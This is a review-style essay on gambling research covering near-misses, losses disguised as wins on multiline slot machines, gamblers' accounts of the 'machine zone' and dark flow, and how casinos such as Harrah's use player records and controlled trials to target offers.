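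*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies, 41 of which covered near-misses, and concluded that near-misses motivate continued play. Ten of the 11 studies that measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, found large responses to near-misses. The effects on emotion and betting varied.

Nine of the studies supported the conclusion about motivation, but Clark was an author of at least four of them, so the nine are not fully independent. Most of the nine measured what people said they wanted to do, and only two are listed as showing persistence in play. The methods varied too much for Barton and colleagues to calculate an average effect size.

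### Pigeons, students and online players

Pisklak and colleagues tested persistence directly. Eight hungry pigeons pecked a disc, and three lights then turned red or stayed dark, one after another from left to right. Three red lights brought food. Red on only the left and middle was a near-miss, and red on only the middle and right was a "far-miss". Each of these came up on 20% of trials, and other losses made up the rest. After 15 sessions the food stopped, and either near-misses or far-misses replaced the wins. Each bird later went through the other condition.

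The pigeons pecked an average of 613 times with extra near-misses and 784 times with extra far-misses, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations in the opposite direction from Skinner's prediction. Eight other birds, tested with blue lights in place of the dark ones, pecked more with extra near-misses (an average of 678 times against 573, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations). Neither difference was statistically significant, but a real effect could easily go undetected in samples this small.

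The version for people was larger, with 296 students. They paid 5 cents a play, from money they had been given or had won in the game, for a one-in-five chance of winning 40 cents. After 300 plays, which 178 students reached, the wins stopped without warning. Among these students, those shown extra near-misses and those shown extra far-misses did not differ significantly in how long they kept playing. The difference was equivalent to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the data were only about 2.4 times as likely under no effect as under the alternative the researchers specified. This is decent evidence against a large effect but little evidence about a small one.

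A third experiment tested the method. Eight more pigeons learned that one coloured light always came before food and another never did. They pecked almost exclusively at the food light, although pecking earned them nothing. Yet once the food had stopped, the birds did not keep working longer when that light appeared on 80% of trials than when it appeared on 20%. Pisklak and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the earlier positive studies, which also measured persistence after wins had stopped. It is equally a reason for caution about their own null results, because a test that does not detect the effect of a reliable food signal might also not detect the effect of a near-miss.

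Winstanley and colleagues found a similar split in rats in 2011. Near-misses made the rats more likely to press the lever that collected winnings, as if they had won, but rats that saw near-misses didn't keep starting new games for longer after the wins stopped.

*The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling* (Palmer, Ferrari and Clark, 2024) reports four experiments on a simulated three-reel machine. One spin in three showed two matching symbols followed by a different one. The researchers registered their analyses in advance, and their *Open Practices Disclosure* records one change, a different statistical test for bet size because the data didn't follow a bell curve.

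| Participants | What the researchers measured | Result after a near-miss, compared with a full-miss |
|---|---|---|
| 169 | Wish to continue and pleasantness | Stronger wish to continue, and more pleasant |
| 148 | Pleasantness, as a repeat | More pleasant again |
| 170 | Time before starting the next spin | Faster |
| 172 | Size of the next bet | Larger |

These results were all statistically significant, but not necessarily large. When about 170 people each serve as their own comparison, an average difference of roughly 0.15 standard deviations is enough to pass the usual test. The finding on pleasantness appeared twice, and it contradicts Clark's own 2009 result.

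### Why the results disagree

A stronger urge to gamble does not always lead to more gambling. In *Scratch card near-miss outcomes increase the urge to gamble*, Stange and Dixon (2020) gave 138 people a winning scratch card, then a second card showing either a near-miss or an ordinary loss. Participants could then cash out or risk all their winnings on another card. The near-miss group reported a stronger urge to gamble than the ordinary-loss group but bought another card no more often.

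Palmer and colleagues did find changes in behaviour, so this can't be the whole explanation. Their participants reacted on the next spin, whereas Pisklak and colleagues measured when people quit. A near-miss could make the next bet faster and larger without affecting when someone quits. Pisklak and colleagues suggest that near-misses might affect the amount bet or the choice of machine. Faster and larger bets would raise a player's expected loss per hour even if sessions didn't get longer. But comparing spins within one session doesn't show that a machine with more near-misses takes more money overall, since players who bet more after near-misses might bet less at other times.

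The choice of comparison also matters. Pisklak's far-miss had two winning symbols out of three, as the near-miss did, and differed only in their position. If near-misses work because they resemble wins, the far-miss should have worked nearly as well, and the experiment would have found little difference. The experiment was a better test of suspense, because a far-miss rules out a win at the first light and a near-miss only at the last. Clark's full-misses, by contrast, stopped further from the line than near-misses did, so they looked further from a win.

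Differences in display may also explain the conflict over pleasantness. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues (2012) found that near-misses that stopped before the line were more pleasant than other losses. A symbol still approaching the line may feel promising, while one that has just passed it may feel like a lost prize. If so, near-misses are sometimes enjoyable, and the urge they produce doesn't always come from frustration.

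The effect of control over the spin is harder to assess. In Clark's 2009 study, near-misses increased the urge to play only when participants had control, but Stange and Dixon found no support for their prediction that people who believed they could control chance would respond differently to a near-miss. On most slot machines, players decide when to spin and how much to bet but don't choose a symbol the way Clark's participants did.

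The experiments also did not reproduce the cost of real gambling. Clark's participants could win 50p or nothing, and Pisklak's students gained an average of 3 cents a play until the wins stopped. Sundali and colleagues examined real bets by 36 people at electronic roulette terminals in a casino and found no evidence that near-misses led to longer play or more bets. Their study is better evidence about gambling with real money than any of these laboratory tasks, but the sample is small and roulette, unlike a slot machine, has no reels.

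### Brain recordings and attention

Most of these participants had no gambling problem, and near-misses may affect heavy gamblers differently. In *Neurophysiological Correlates of Near-Wins in Gambling*, Dores, Peixoto and colleagues (2024) reviewed 15 studies that recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 443 participants. They looked at two signals, the P300 and feedback-related negativity. The P300 is a positive wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after a result and tends to be larger for surprising or motivating events. Feedback-related negativity comes slightly earlier and is usually stronger when a result is bad or worse than expected.

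Wins produced the largest P300. In some studies near-misses produced a larger P300 than ordinary losses, but in others it was similar after both. Results for feedback-related negativity were just as inconsistent. Problem gamblers had a larger P300 after near-misses than after ordinary losses, while other people responded similarly to both. This comparison rests on three studies with a total of 57 problem gamblers, and it can't show whether a stronger response to near-misses leads to heavy gambling or results from it. Dores and colleagues considered the methods too inconsistent for any definite conclusion.

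Grant and Provost (2025), in *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines*, tested whether relabelling near-misses could make them less eye-catching. They tracked the eyes of 24 recreational gamblers during 132 simulated spins, 36 of which were near-misses. Half the participants then practised a matching task that linked pictures of near-misses with the word "loss", and the other half learned to link them with "almost". Everyone then played again.

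In the "loss" group, the average number of near-misses on which participants looked at the misplaced symbol fell from 11 to 6 out of 36. In the "almost" group, it rose from 10 to 14. Time spent looking at the symbol fell from 646 to 451 milliseconds in the "loss" group and rose from 489 to 760 in the "almost" group. These effects are large, with the training accounting for about half of the relevant variation in each measure, but estimates from groups of 12 people are often too high.

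Grant and Provost suggest that therapists could teach clients to call near-misses losses. This might affect choices, because in an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, people who had learned "almost" were more likely to pick a machine that showed near-misses than people who had learned "loss". But Grant and Provost's participants played with virtual credits for a fixed number of spins, so they could not stop early.

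## Laboratory experiments on losses disguised as wins

Unlike a near-miss, which pays nothing, a loss disguised as a win pays less than the player staked. If a player bets 10 cents on each of nine lines and one line pays 30 cents, the player has lost 60 cents, but the machine highlights the line, counts up the 30 cents and plays a jingle. After a spin that pays nothing, it goes quiet. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) quotes the game designer Nathan Leland as saying that "positive reinforcement hides loss."

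### More lines, more jingles

Disguised losses become common when people bet on many lines at once. If each of n lines paid independently with probability p, the chance of at least one paying would be:

**P(at least one line pays) = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

With p at 5%, one line would pay on 5% of spins, nine lines on 37% and twenty lines on 64%.

The lines on a slot machine cross the same grid of symbols, so wins on different lines tend to occur together. In the game Money Storm, a logo in the first position of a line pays two credits, and many lines start from the same position. A single spin can therefore pay on nine lines and return 18 credits on a stake of 20. For *The maximum rewards at the minimum price*, Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues (2011) played 5,000 spins of Money Storm on one line and 5,000 on 20 lines. The game paid something on 15.4% of the single-line spins and 47.8% of the 20-line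 spins. If the lines had paid independently, the second figure would have been about 96%.

Most of the increase came from losses disguised as wins, which rose from zero to 29.7% of spins. Spins that returned at least the stake rose only from 15.4% to 18.2%. With 20 lines in play, 62% of the spins that the machine presented as wins lost money.

The return to player was 90.5% with either one line or 20, because each line is a separate bet with the same average return, even when wins on different lines are linked. But at one credit a line, a 20-line spin costs 20 times as much as a single-line spin. The 20-line spins lost 9,496 credits, or about $190, and the single-line spins lost 475 credits, or $9.50. Betting 20 credits on one line would lose as much on average as spreading them over 20 lines.

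Dixon and colleagues worked through every possible outcome of Lobstermania, the game described earlier, and found the same pattern:

| Lines played | Returns at least the stake | Loss disguised as a win | Pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 8.7% | 10.7% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

Adding a sixth line makes real wins rarer, presumably because a common five-credit prize covers a five-credit stake but not a six-credit one. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* describes similar losses in roulette, which occur when one of a player's bets wins less than the others lose.

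### Miscounting the wins

Many people mistake these losses for wins. *The Player and The Machine* (Graydon, 2017) describes an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which novices played 50 spins and judged each one. When they met a disguised loss, 82.5% of them called it a win. Excluding those who sounded unsure, the figure was 61%.

Graydon later tested 132 people who had played slot machines in the past year. They first watched a seven-minute tutorial that pointed out the stake and payout counters, but 70% still labelled both disguised losses as gains. The wording of the question may have raised that figure, because Graydon asked whether they had gained or lost credits. A slot machine deducts the stake before the reels spin, so even a small payout adds credits at the end.

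Players' estimates of how often they won avoid this problem, because researchers asked how many times players had won more than they wagered. In another of Jensen's experiments, novices gave higher estimates for a game with disguised losses on 10.7% of spins than for one with 3.8%, although both had a similar number of real wins. But Templeton and colleagues found in 2015 that players overestimated their wins more on a machine with 18% disguised losses than on one with 30%. Perhaps players become suspicious when they keep hearing jingles while their balance falls.

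The mistake is also fairly easy to correct. Graydon showed students an animation of under four minutes that explained disguised losses, and the students who watched it did not overestimate how often they had won.

### What the sound contributes

*The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 96 gamblers, most of them recruited at the entrance to an Ontario slots venue. Each person played 200 spins with winning sounds and 200 without, and half started with the silent version. Each set of 200 contained 28 real wins, 28 losses disguised as wins and 144 ordinary losses.

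The gamblers estimated that they had won 36 times with sound and 33 times without. The true number was 28, so they overestimated by about 29% and 18%. The researchers reported 24% and 15%, which result from dividing the extra wins by 33, the estimate without sound, instead of by 28.

Over 200 spins, people overestimated their wins by about five with the sound off and by about three more with it on. The experiment had no version without disguised losses, so the first five could have come from the animations, which stayed on, or from ordinary counting errors. The silent version also removed the sound from real wins, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a jingle after a loss.

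Of the 91 people who stated a preference, 66 preferred the version with sound. The gamblers also rated it more exciting, though no more pleasant.

Dixon, Collins and colleagues (2015), in *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, better isolated the effect of the winning sounds. They divided 157 people among three versions of a game, and each person played 300 spins. Disguised losses came with winning sounds in the first version and silence in the second. In the third, a negative sound followed every loss, disguised or not. Most people who heard the winning sounds classified disguised losses as wins, and as a group they overestimated how often they had won. Most who heard the negative sound recognised disguised losses as losses, and as a group they accurately estimated how often they had won.

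Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) reported in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* that removing the sound made little difference, perhaps because the animations still played. If so, a rule such as Britain's ban on celebrating losses disguised as wins in online slots needs to cover animations as well as sound.

Scarfe and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 73 and 70 students. Each student played 200 spins with the usual sounds and 200 with negative ones. The negative sounds followed all losses in the first experiment, but in the second they followed only disguised losses, which made up 19.5% of spins.

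Every session contained 27 real wins. In both experiments, students who started with the usual sounds estimated about 50 wins for that session and 38 for the one with negative sounds. Students who started with the negative sounds gave similar estimates for both sessions, with averages between 44 and 53. Since everyone gave both estimates at the end, one session could have affected their memory of the other. Even the lowest average was well above 27, so these experiments did not reproduce the accurate estimates found in 2015.

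Students who had already played the usual version enjoyed the one with negative sounds less, which might discourage game makers from using such sounds.

### Pauses and bodily responses

Players usually pause longer before the next spin after a bigger win, so researchers use the pause as a rough measure of reward. In 2014, Dixon, Graydon and colleagues compared pauses after a two-credit payout on a one-line game, where it was a win, and on a 20-line game, where it meant a loss of 18 credits. Players paused for about the same time after each. They may have found the two results equally rewarding, or just waited for the same short display to finish.

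Scarfe and colleagues avoided this problem by using positive and negative sounds of the same length. In a comparison of students' first sessions in the first experiment, the negative sound made the pause after a disguised loss more like the pause after an ordinary loss and less like that after a small win. In the second experiment's first sessions, the negative sound changed only the difference between disguised losses and small wins. The sound therefore seems to affect how people react to the outcome, beyond the time it takes to play.

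However, the reaction to a disguised loss can somewhat resemble the reaction to a win and still be much weaker. Graydon's 132 gamblers paused for an average of 2.5 seconds after an ordinary loss, 3.1 seconds after a disguised loss and 7.7 seconds after a real win. The real wins were larger, which explains some of the gap. The extra 0.6 seconds after a disguised loss also slows play slightly, which by itself reduces the expected loss per hour.

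Measurements of the body are harder to interpret because two experiments produced opposite results. In the 2010 experiment, Dixon and colleagues gave student novices $200 to play a real Lobstermania machine at $3.75 a spin. Skin conductance rose by similar amounts after real wins and disguised losses, and by less after ordinary losses, but the students' hearts slowed noticeably only after real wins. In the 2015 experiment, skin responses to disguised losses resembled those to ordinary losses, but hearts slowed after disguised losses much as they did after wins.

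The 2013 experiment found a third pattern, in which skin responses grew with the size of the payout. Sound increased these responses overall, but there was no sign that it affected responses to disguised losses differently. Barton and colleagues also found mixed results for both measures in their 2017 review. Part of the problem is that researchers sometimes treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that two responses are the same, but groups of about 40 people are too small to establish that.

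### Do people play longer or lose more?

Barton and colleagues found 11 studies of disguised losses, nine of them Canadian. In five of the 11, players overestimated their wins. The behavioural evidence was about pauses and the games people preferred, and none of the studies showed that disguised losses made people play longer.

Gamblers' preference for multiline games is weaker evidence that disguised losses appeal to them than it may seem. In the 2014 experiment, 94% of experienced gamblers preferred a 20-line game with many disguised losses to a one-line game with none, but the 20-line game also cost 20 times as much per spin and gave players more to watch. When Templeton and colleagues let gamblers choose how many lines to play, they chose all 15 on most spins and usually dropped to one only when their credits were running out. They may have liked the frequent payouts. Harrigan and colleagues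 suggest that gamblers may also want to avoid the regret of seeing a winning combination on a line they haven't bought. Absorption in the game may matter too.

Graydon, Stange and Dixon (2018), in *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, kept the number of lines constant. They gave 33 students a choice of four 20-line games, each with 19 real wins in 100 spins. Two games returned 115% of the money staked and two returned 85%. In each pair, one game had 14 disguised losses and the other had none.

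After 100 spins, the students picked a game to continue playing:

| Return over 100 spins | With disguised losses | Without disguised losses |
|---|---|---|
| 115% | 19 students | 8 students |
| 85% | 5 students | 1 student |

The difference between the two 115% games was statistically significant, and students also rated the one with disguised losses as more enjoyable, at 75 out of 100 compared with 53. They rated the 85% game with disguised losses lower than the one without, at 30 compared with 41, but this difference narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. Real slot machines lose players money in the long run, so the clear preference applies to winning spells. The games without disguised losses also needed larger wins to keep the returns equal, which could have influenced the choice in either direction.

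Graydon's thesis includes more direct tests of persistence. In the first, 69 novices played 100 spins containing either 6 or 30 disguised losses, and could then stop or keep playing. They were not told that almost every further spin would lose. On average, they continued for 3.3 spins after the version with 6 disguised losses and 4.8 after the version with 30. The difference was not significant, but nearly two-thirds of the students stopped at once, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect.

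The 132 gamblers saw 5, 12 or 27 disguised losses in 100 spins, and this time they were ahead when the losses began. They then played 11.8, 12.5 and 8.1 more spins, so the game with the most disguised losses led to the shortest play. People at higher risk of gambling problems continued longest after the game with 12, which Graydon interprets as a possible "sweet spot", but that result comes from only 21 people split among three games. As in the student experiment, Graydon kept the overall return the same, so changing the number of disguised losses also changed the size of the real wins.

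A third experiment put disguised losses into the losing streak, which is closer to what happens on a real machine. One group of gamblers saw two of them and the other saw up to 19. Graydon and colleagues report that the second group played significantly longer. This is the best experimental evidence that disguised losses prolong play, but a disguised loss returns part of the stake, so the second group was losing money more slowly. Even a player who understood every result might reasonably have stayed longer. A better test would give both groups the same payouts but add celebratory feedback for only one.

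Scarfe and colleagues came close to that design, but they fixed the number of spins, so they could not test whether the negative sound made people stop sooner. Participants in these laboratory studies also played with money from the researchers, so the studies cannot establish how much more of their own money, if any, people lose because of the celebrations.

Leino and colleagues (2016) examined records from real gambling machines instead. According to Graydon and colleagues, the records showed that players were more likely to continue after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one. The jingle may have encouraged them, but a disguised loss also leaves a player with some credit, while an ordinary loss can use up the last of it. Comparing only players who could still afford another spin would help separate these explanations.

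## What machine gamblers say about their play

Betting records can show that someone kept playing after a loss, but not why. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed gamblers in Las Vegas, and many told her that they no longer played to win but to stay in the "machine zone," an absorbed state in which nothing else seemed to matter. Her book *Addiction by Design* (2012) is the best-known account of this state.

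Schüll did her research between 1992 and 2007, including an unbroken stay of 18 months. She first studied casino architecture and management, then local residents who gambled, and finally the machines. She met most of the gamblers at a clinic where she interned or at Gamblers Anonymous meetings. Most called themselves addicts or problem gamblers. She also interviewed executives, game developers and marketers.

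### Mollie and Patsy

Mollie worked in room reservations at a large casino hotel. Her husband had taught her video poker, in which the machine deals five cards, the player chooses which to keep, and the machine replaces the rest. At first she played for short spells at weekends. Later she spent whole pay cheques in two-day sessions and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing.

One machine gambler told Schüll that winning had excited her at first. Over time she understood her chances better but found it harder to stop, and she put whatever she won back into the machine. "The thing people never understand is that I'm not playing to win," she said. She compared the zone to the eye of a storm, where she could see the machine clearly while everything else spun around her. She also said her gambling was about being trapped, not about enjoyment.

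Patsy, whom Schüll describes in *Gambled Away*, discovered video poker on trips to the grocery store, where she could lose the food money in 20 minutes. Ten years later she was playing before work, at lunch, on every break and all weekend. She ate with her husband and daughter only when they met in casinos, and often slept in her van in the car park. She worked in the state's food stamp office, where she listened all day to people who had no food or faced violence at home. She said the machines were like heaven because she didn't have to talk to them.

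Other gamblers with jobs in sales or service also wanted a rest from people. Some put upside-down coin cups on the neighbouring machines so that nobody would sit there. Sharon, a card dealer who had trained as a doctor, brought her own drinks and cigarettes to keep waitresses away.

Winning could also interrupt play. Lola, a waitress with four children, said that "winning can disappoint me, especially if I win right away." In Schüll's earlier article *Digital Gambling* (2005), Sharon said she would rather "spend two hours losing a jackpot" than cash it out, because collecting it meant waiting for the coins to drop or for staff to pay her.

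Money still mattered because the zone ended when the credits ran out. Betting less and playing slowly makes money last longer, and Shelly cut her bet from five credits to one when she had only 20 left. But Julie, a student, played faster as her credits ran low, giving up time at the machine for a chance to reach the zone before they were gone.

### Removing the pauses

Casinos had their own reasons to want fewer interruptions. The industry calls the time a player spends at a machine "time on device". Schüll quotes Leslie Cummings, an industry analyst who measured "gaming productivity" by how much each customer bets in a given period and recommended cutting "dead time" from play.

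On an old slot machine, a player inserted coins, pulled a lever, watched the reels and collected any winnings from a tray. Cummings estimated that people played about 300 games an hour with a lever and that a button could double this to 600. Players could keep a hand on the button between games. Experienced video poker players reached 900 hands an hour, or one every four seconds.

Credits removed the work of handling coins. Someone betting five or six nickels a game had to feed them in one by one, and sometimes dropped one or inserted it too fast for the machine to register. With credits, the machine deducts the stake. This also made bigger bets practical, since a bet of five nickels on each of nine lines would need 45 coins for every spin. Winnings go straight onto the credit meter, so the player can bet them again without holding the money.

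Note acceptors reduce players' trips and waits for change. A $20 note buys 400 nickel credits at once, enough for many games. Barcoded tickets shorten the gap between machines more than the gap between spins, because players no longer have to wait for hundreds of coins to fall and can put the ticket into another machine.

A comfortable chair removes a reason to get up, though it doesn't make any single game faster. One design firm rounded off seat edges that would otherwise press on arteries and make players' legs go numb. A manufacturer slanted its screens at 38 degrees so that players wouldn't slouch and tire. Some machines let players order a drink or call a mechanic from their seats.

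The manufacturer Silicon Gaming matched the speed of its video poker to the player. The game normally showed animated hands dealing the cards, but it sped up for fast players and eventually dropped the animation. Gardner Grout, who worked there, first told Schüll that the company wanted to make the most entertaining slot machines, but later admitted that "people don't really want to be entertained." Bonus animations interrupted the absorption that heavy players wanted, so the company shortened them.

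Grout's admission is valuable because it doesn't depend on what gamblers said after seeking help. He had a commercial reason to find out what kept people playing, and his company changed its games as a result.

Some players also stopped making decisions. Several said that choosing cards had attracted them to video poker, but Sharon eventually stopped looking at the cards. She pressed the buttons rapidly and watched her credits rise and fall. Some Australian machines had an AutoPlay button that pressed play for the player, and a designer told Schüll that people in South Carolina got the same result by jamming a toothpick into the play button.

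Schüll argues that addiction develops from the interaction between player and machine, and that neither causes it alone. Her interviews make it plausible that removing pauses deepens absorption, but they can't measure how much longer anyone played because of a button or a note acceptor. These features spread while casinos were also opening all over Las Vegas and machines were appearing in supermarkets and petrol stations.

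### Gamblers in other countries

British gamblers also disliked waiting. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* describes interviews and focus groups that Thompson, Hollings and Griffiths held with 48 people, some of whom had no gambling problem. One problem gambler had moved from the roulette table to a roulette machine because the table was too slow.

In *The 'Merry-Go-Round' of Habitual Relapse*, Oakes, Pols and Lawn (2019) studied why people in South Australia went back to poker machines after trying to stop. They spoke to 54 people, including gamblers, relatives and support workers. Some gamblers described something very like the zone. One of them, Kath, said her worries faded as she became fixed on the screen.

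But these gamblers cared much more about winning than Mollie did. Kath and her husband would sit at the machines planning to buy a new carpet with their winnings, then fetch another $50. Others hoped for a win that would repair the damage their gambling had done, which Oakes and colleagues call a "mythical win". A woman who had stolen money to gamble imagined winning $2,000 and giving half of it back, although she knew the odds.

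For *I want control and I imagine I have it* (2025), Gerle, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed ten people in Sweden with serious gambling problems. The interviewees described entering a "bubble" where time stood still and they felt calm and in control. Some could enter it at any time of day, in bed, on the bus or in the toilet. They, too, hoped for a big win. One said that stopping meant certain trouble, while continuing at least offered a chance of getting out of it.

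So compulsive gamblers can still care about winning. A person can find a small win annoying at the machine and still badly need a large one to pay off debts. Mollie's indifference may also have come only at a late stage, since winning excited her when she started.

Not all gamblers want to be alone. Kath played with her husband, and Hildebrandt-Eriksen's (2010) ethnography of Danish gambling halls emphasises how varied and social machine gambling can be.

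### Measuring "dark flow"

Psychologists call complete absorption in an activity "flow", usually when they regard the activity as worthwhile, such as making music. Mike Dixon and colleagues at the University of Waterloo call absorption in slot machine play "dark flow" because players in this state may lose more time and money than they intended.

Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, tested 136 regular slot players in the lobby of an Ontario casino. Each played 250 spins on a 20-line game and 250 on a one-line game, at 20 cents a spin. After each game, participants rated how far five statements applied to them, from "not at all" to "extremely":

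- they were fully occupied with the game
- they forgot everything around them
- they lost track of time
- they were deeply concentrated
- they lost connection with the outside world.

None of the five mentions pleasure. Participants rated that separately, with statements about feeling happy or content and having fun.

People with more severe gambling problems or more symptoms of depression reported much more dark flow. Dixon and colleagues suggest that some depressed people gamble because absorption stops them from dwelling on their troubles. The same laboratory repeated the measurements in 2019 and in 2021, the second time in Kruger, Dixon and colleagues' *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*. The table shows the correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

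| Study | Players | Dark flow and gambling problems | Dark flow and depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 136 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 2019 | 129 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 2021 | 110 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

In the latest study, the link with gambling problems was much weaker and the link with depression disappeared. Kruger and colleagues blame their method of interrupting players every 50 spins to ask what they were thinking about, which probably broke the players' absorption. But the 2019 study also interrupted players and still found the link with depression.

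Differences in recruitment may explain part of the drop for gambling problems. The 2017 researchers sought out problem gamblers, who made up 29% of their sample, compared with 12% in 2021. Correlations tend to be larger when a sample includes more people at the extremes. None of these results can show whether depression leads people to seek absorption or heavy gambling makes them depressed.

In the 2021 study, among people playing their first game, those on 20 lines were thinking about the game at an average of 4.3 of the six interruptions, compared with 3.3 for those on one line. They also reported fewer negative feelings. This may reflect less boredom rather than relief from distress, because the negative statements included being bored and thinking about other things.

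### Pleasure, relief and regret

The claim that compulsive gamblers don't enjoy playing could mean that they feel no pleasure at the machine, that they feel only relief from something worse, or that they later regret playing, even if they enjoyed it at the time.

Many gamblers do feel some pleasure. In the 2021 study, the average rating for positive feelings was just below "moderately", and people who were more absorbed tended to enjoy the game more, with a correlation of 0.62. Kruger and colleagues describe dark flow as pleasurable, which is hard to reconcile with Mollie's account. *The Mediating Effect of Gambling Motives* cites research in which problem gamblers reported feeling more excited and relaxed while gambling than other gamblers did.

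In both the 2017 and 2021 studies, however, people with worse gambling problems enjoyed the games about as much as everyone else. If pleasure drove them to gamble more, we might expect them to enjoy it more. The result fits the idea that wanting can grow without liking, but only loosely, because nobody measured wanting. As in the other laboratory studies, participants weren't risking their own money.

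A person can feel relief without feeling pleasure. One woman told Oakes and colleagues that after her husband died she felt like crying all day, and the poker machines were the only place she could go. Robert Hunter, a psychologist who treated gamblers in Las Vegas, told Schüll that his patients talked about numbness and escape rather than excitement.

Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. It could explain why people keep playing without enjoyment even if their wanting has not grown as incentive salience predicts. Interviews can't easily separate the two explanations. Patsy, for instance, said that whenever she wasn't playing, her whole being was directed towards getting back into the zone. That could describe a strong pull towards the machines, a need to escape from the rest of her life, or both.

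Gambling can also cause the distress it then relieves. The Swedish gamblers told Gerle and colleagues that the worse their lives became outside the bubble, the more they wanted to go back in. Oakes and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which planning the next session helped people avoid the shame of the last one.

Gamblers often regretted their play afterwards. Nick, a 65-year-old member of a support group, said that "it's feeling good when you're doing it", but that he felt terrible when he got home after losing his money. A support worker said that some clients still loved the buzz, though most hated the machines by the time they sought help. This regret was largely about money, and Nick might have gone home happy if he had won. His regret is therefore poor evidence that he disliked playing at the time, though it is good evidence that the session wasn't worth what it cost him.

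### How far the accounts apply

Most of the gamblers quoted here had sought help or joined a support group, so they are not typical customers. *Risky Business* (Livingstone and Woolley, 2007) estimated from survey data in Victoria, Australia, that problem gamblers made up 2.9% of people who had played gaming machines in the past year and 28% of those who played every week.

Mollie's experience may therefore be rare among everyone who ever plays but fairly common among the people in a venue on a given night. In one survey that Livingstone and Woolley cite, problem gamblers visited venues an average of 4.3 times a week, while gamblers without problems visited twice a week. A researcher who visited at random would therefore be about twice as likely to meet any given problem gambler as any given gambler without problems. Yet such surveys can miss the heaviest players. In New South Wales, researchers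 heard that people who came every night and gambled heavily were reluctant to take part.

Support groups may also influence how people describe their gambling. On one day in 2002, Schüll interviewed a young waitress who lived in a trailer park and a businessman from a wealthy suburb, and found their descriptions of playing almost interchangeable. She attributes this to the machines they shared. But people who attend meetings hear other gamblers' stories and may pick up the same phrases. The Swedish researchers noticed that their participants' accounts often sounded like confessions, and someone who is ashamed of gambling may play down how much they enjoyed it.

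It is hard to study the zone without relying on gamblers' memories, because stopping people to ask about it tends to end it. Questionnaires given right after play leave less time to forget, but people answer them before they have gone home and counted what they lost.

Las Vegas is also an unusual place to study gambling, since most residents depend on the industry for a living and can gamble at the grocery store. The Australian and Swedish interviews suggest that players elsewhere also become absorbed, but they give much less support to the idea that compulsive gamblers stop caring about winning.

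## How casinos and betting sites use records of each player

A casino can record how fast a gambler plays, how much she bets and when she last came in, though it can't tell whether she is in the machine zone. Casinos and betting sites use these records mainly to estimate what each customer is worth and which offer will bring them back. The same records can help staff find customers who are losing control of their gambling.

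### From the card to the offer

In a casino, the record starts with a loyalty card, which players put into the machine to earn free meals, rooms or bets. Online, the player's account does the same job. The operator then repeats these steps:

1. It logs each bet, including the game, the time and the result.
2. It estimates from this history how much the player will lose in future.
3. It sets a budget for the player and picks an offer.
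4. It records whether the player returns and how much they bet, ideally alongside similar players who got a different offer or none.
5. It updates the estimate and chooses the next offer.

Suppose someone visits twice a month and plays for two hours each time, betting $1 a spin at 600 spins an hour on a machine with a 92% return. The expected loss is $48 an hour, or $192 a month. The player might finish a given month $100 ahead or $500 behind, but that is mostly luck, so the casino budgets from the expected loss.

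If the casino gives back 20% (an illustrative rate), the player gets $38.40 in free play. The player has to bet this money, so at a 92% return it costs the casino about $35, or less if the player bets the winnings again. If the offer leads to an extra two-hour visit, which is worth $96 to the casino, the casino gains about $61. If the player would have come anyway, it loses the $35. To break even, more than a third of the people who use the offer must make an extra visit because of it.

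The casino therefore has to know what customers would have done without the offer, and a controlled experiment is the most reliable way to find out.

### Harrah's experiments

The American casino chain Harrah's launched a loyalty card in 1997 and hired Gary Loveman, a Harvard Business School professor, as chief operating officer the following year. Binkley (2000) reported in *Lucky Numbers* that by 2000 the chain had run thousands of trials to find out what gets people to gamble more. Its database covered 16 million gamblers and recorded details such as how fast they played. One executive called the approach "Pavlovian marketing".

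In one trial, Harrah's tested two offers on similar groups of frequent slot players from Jackson, Mississippi. One group got a typical $125 package of a free room, two steak meals and $30 in chips, while the other got only $60 in chips. The cheaper offer produced far more gambling, and profit from the revised promotion later nearly doubled to $60 per person per trip.

Loveman (2003) wrote in *Diamonds in the Data Mine* that customers often preferred chips because they enjoyed the anticipation and excitement of gambling. The trial doesn't establish this, because it measured how much people bet, and chips would lead to more betting than steak whether customers liked gambling or only wanted to do it.

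Another trial targeted monthly visitors who lived nearby and pressed the slot buttons quickly. Harrah's sent them offers that expired in consecutive two-week periods, and their average rose from 1.1 to 1.4 trips a month. Binkley gives no control-group figure for this trial, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

Harrah's also tested whether gamblers notice small changes in a machine's odds. Loveman suspected that they don't, in which case casinos could pay out a little less. The return-to-player simulations described earlier suggest he was right about most players.

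When customers gambled less than usual, Harrah's wrote or phoned to offer them a free meal, a show ticket or cash. It called this "intervening". Loveman writes that the company invited customers back for a special event if they had lost money on their last visit. The invitation may have been ordinary hospitality, but it also reached people when they might want to win their money back.

*Player Development*, from CDC Gaming Reports, describes a trade panel on how to keep gamblers who storm out after a losing session, vowing never to return. Some efforts start before the customer leaves. *Harrahs Case Study*, by the consultancy Olson Zaltman, describes "real time loyalty and marketing interventions" on the slot floor, meant to change guests' behaviour and increase the company's share of their spending.

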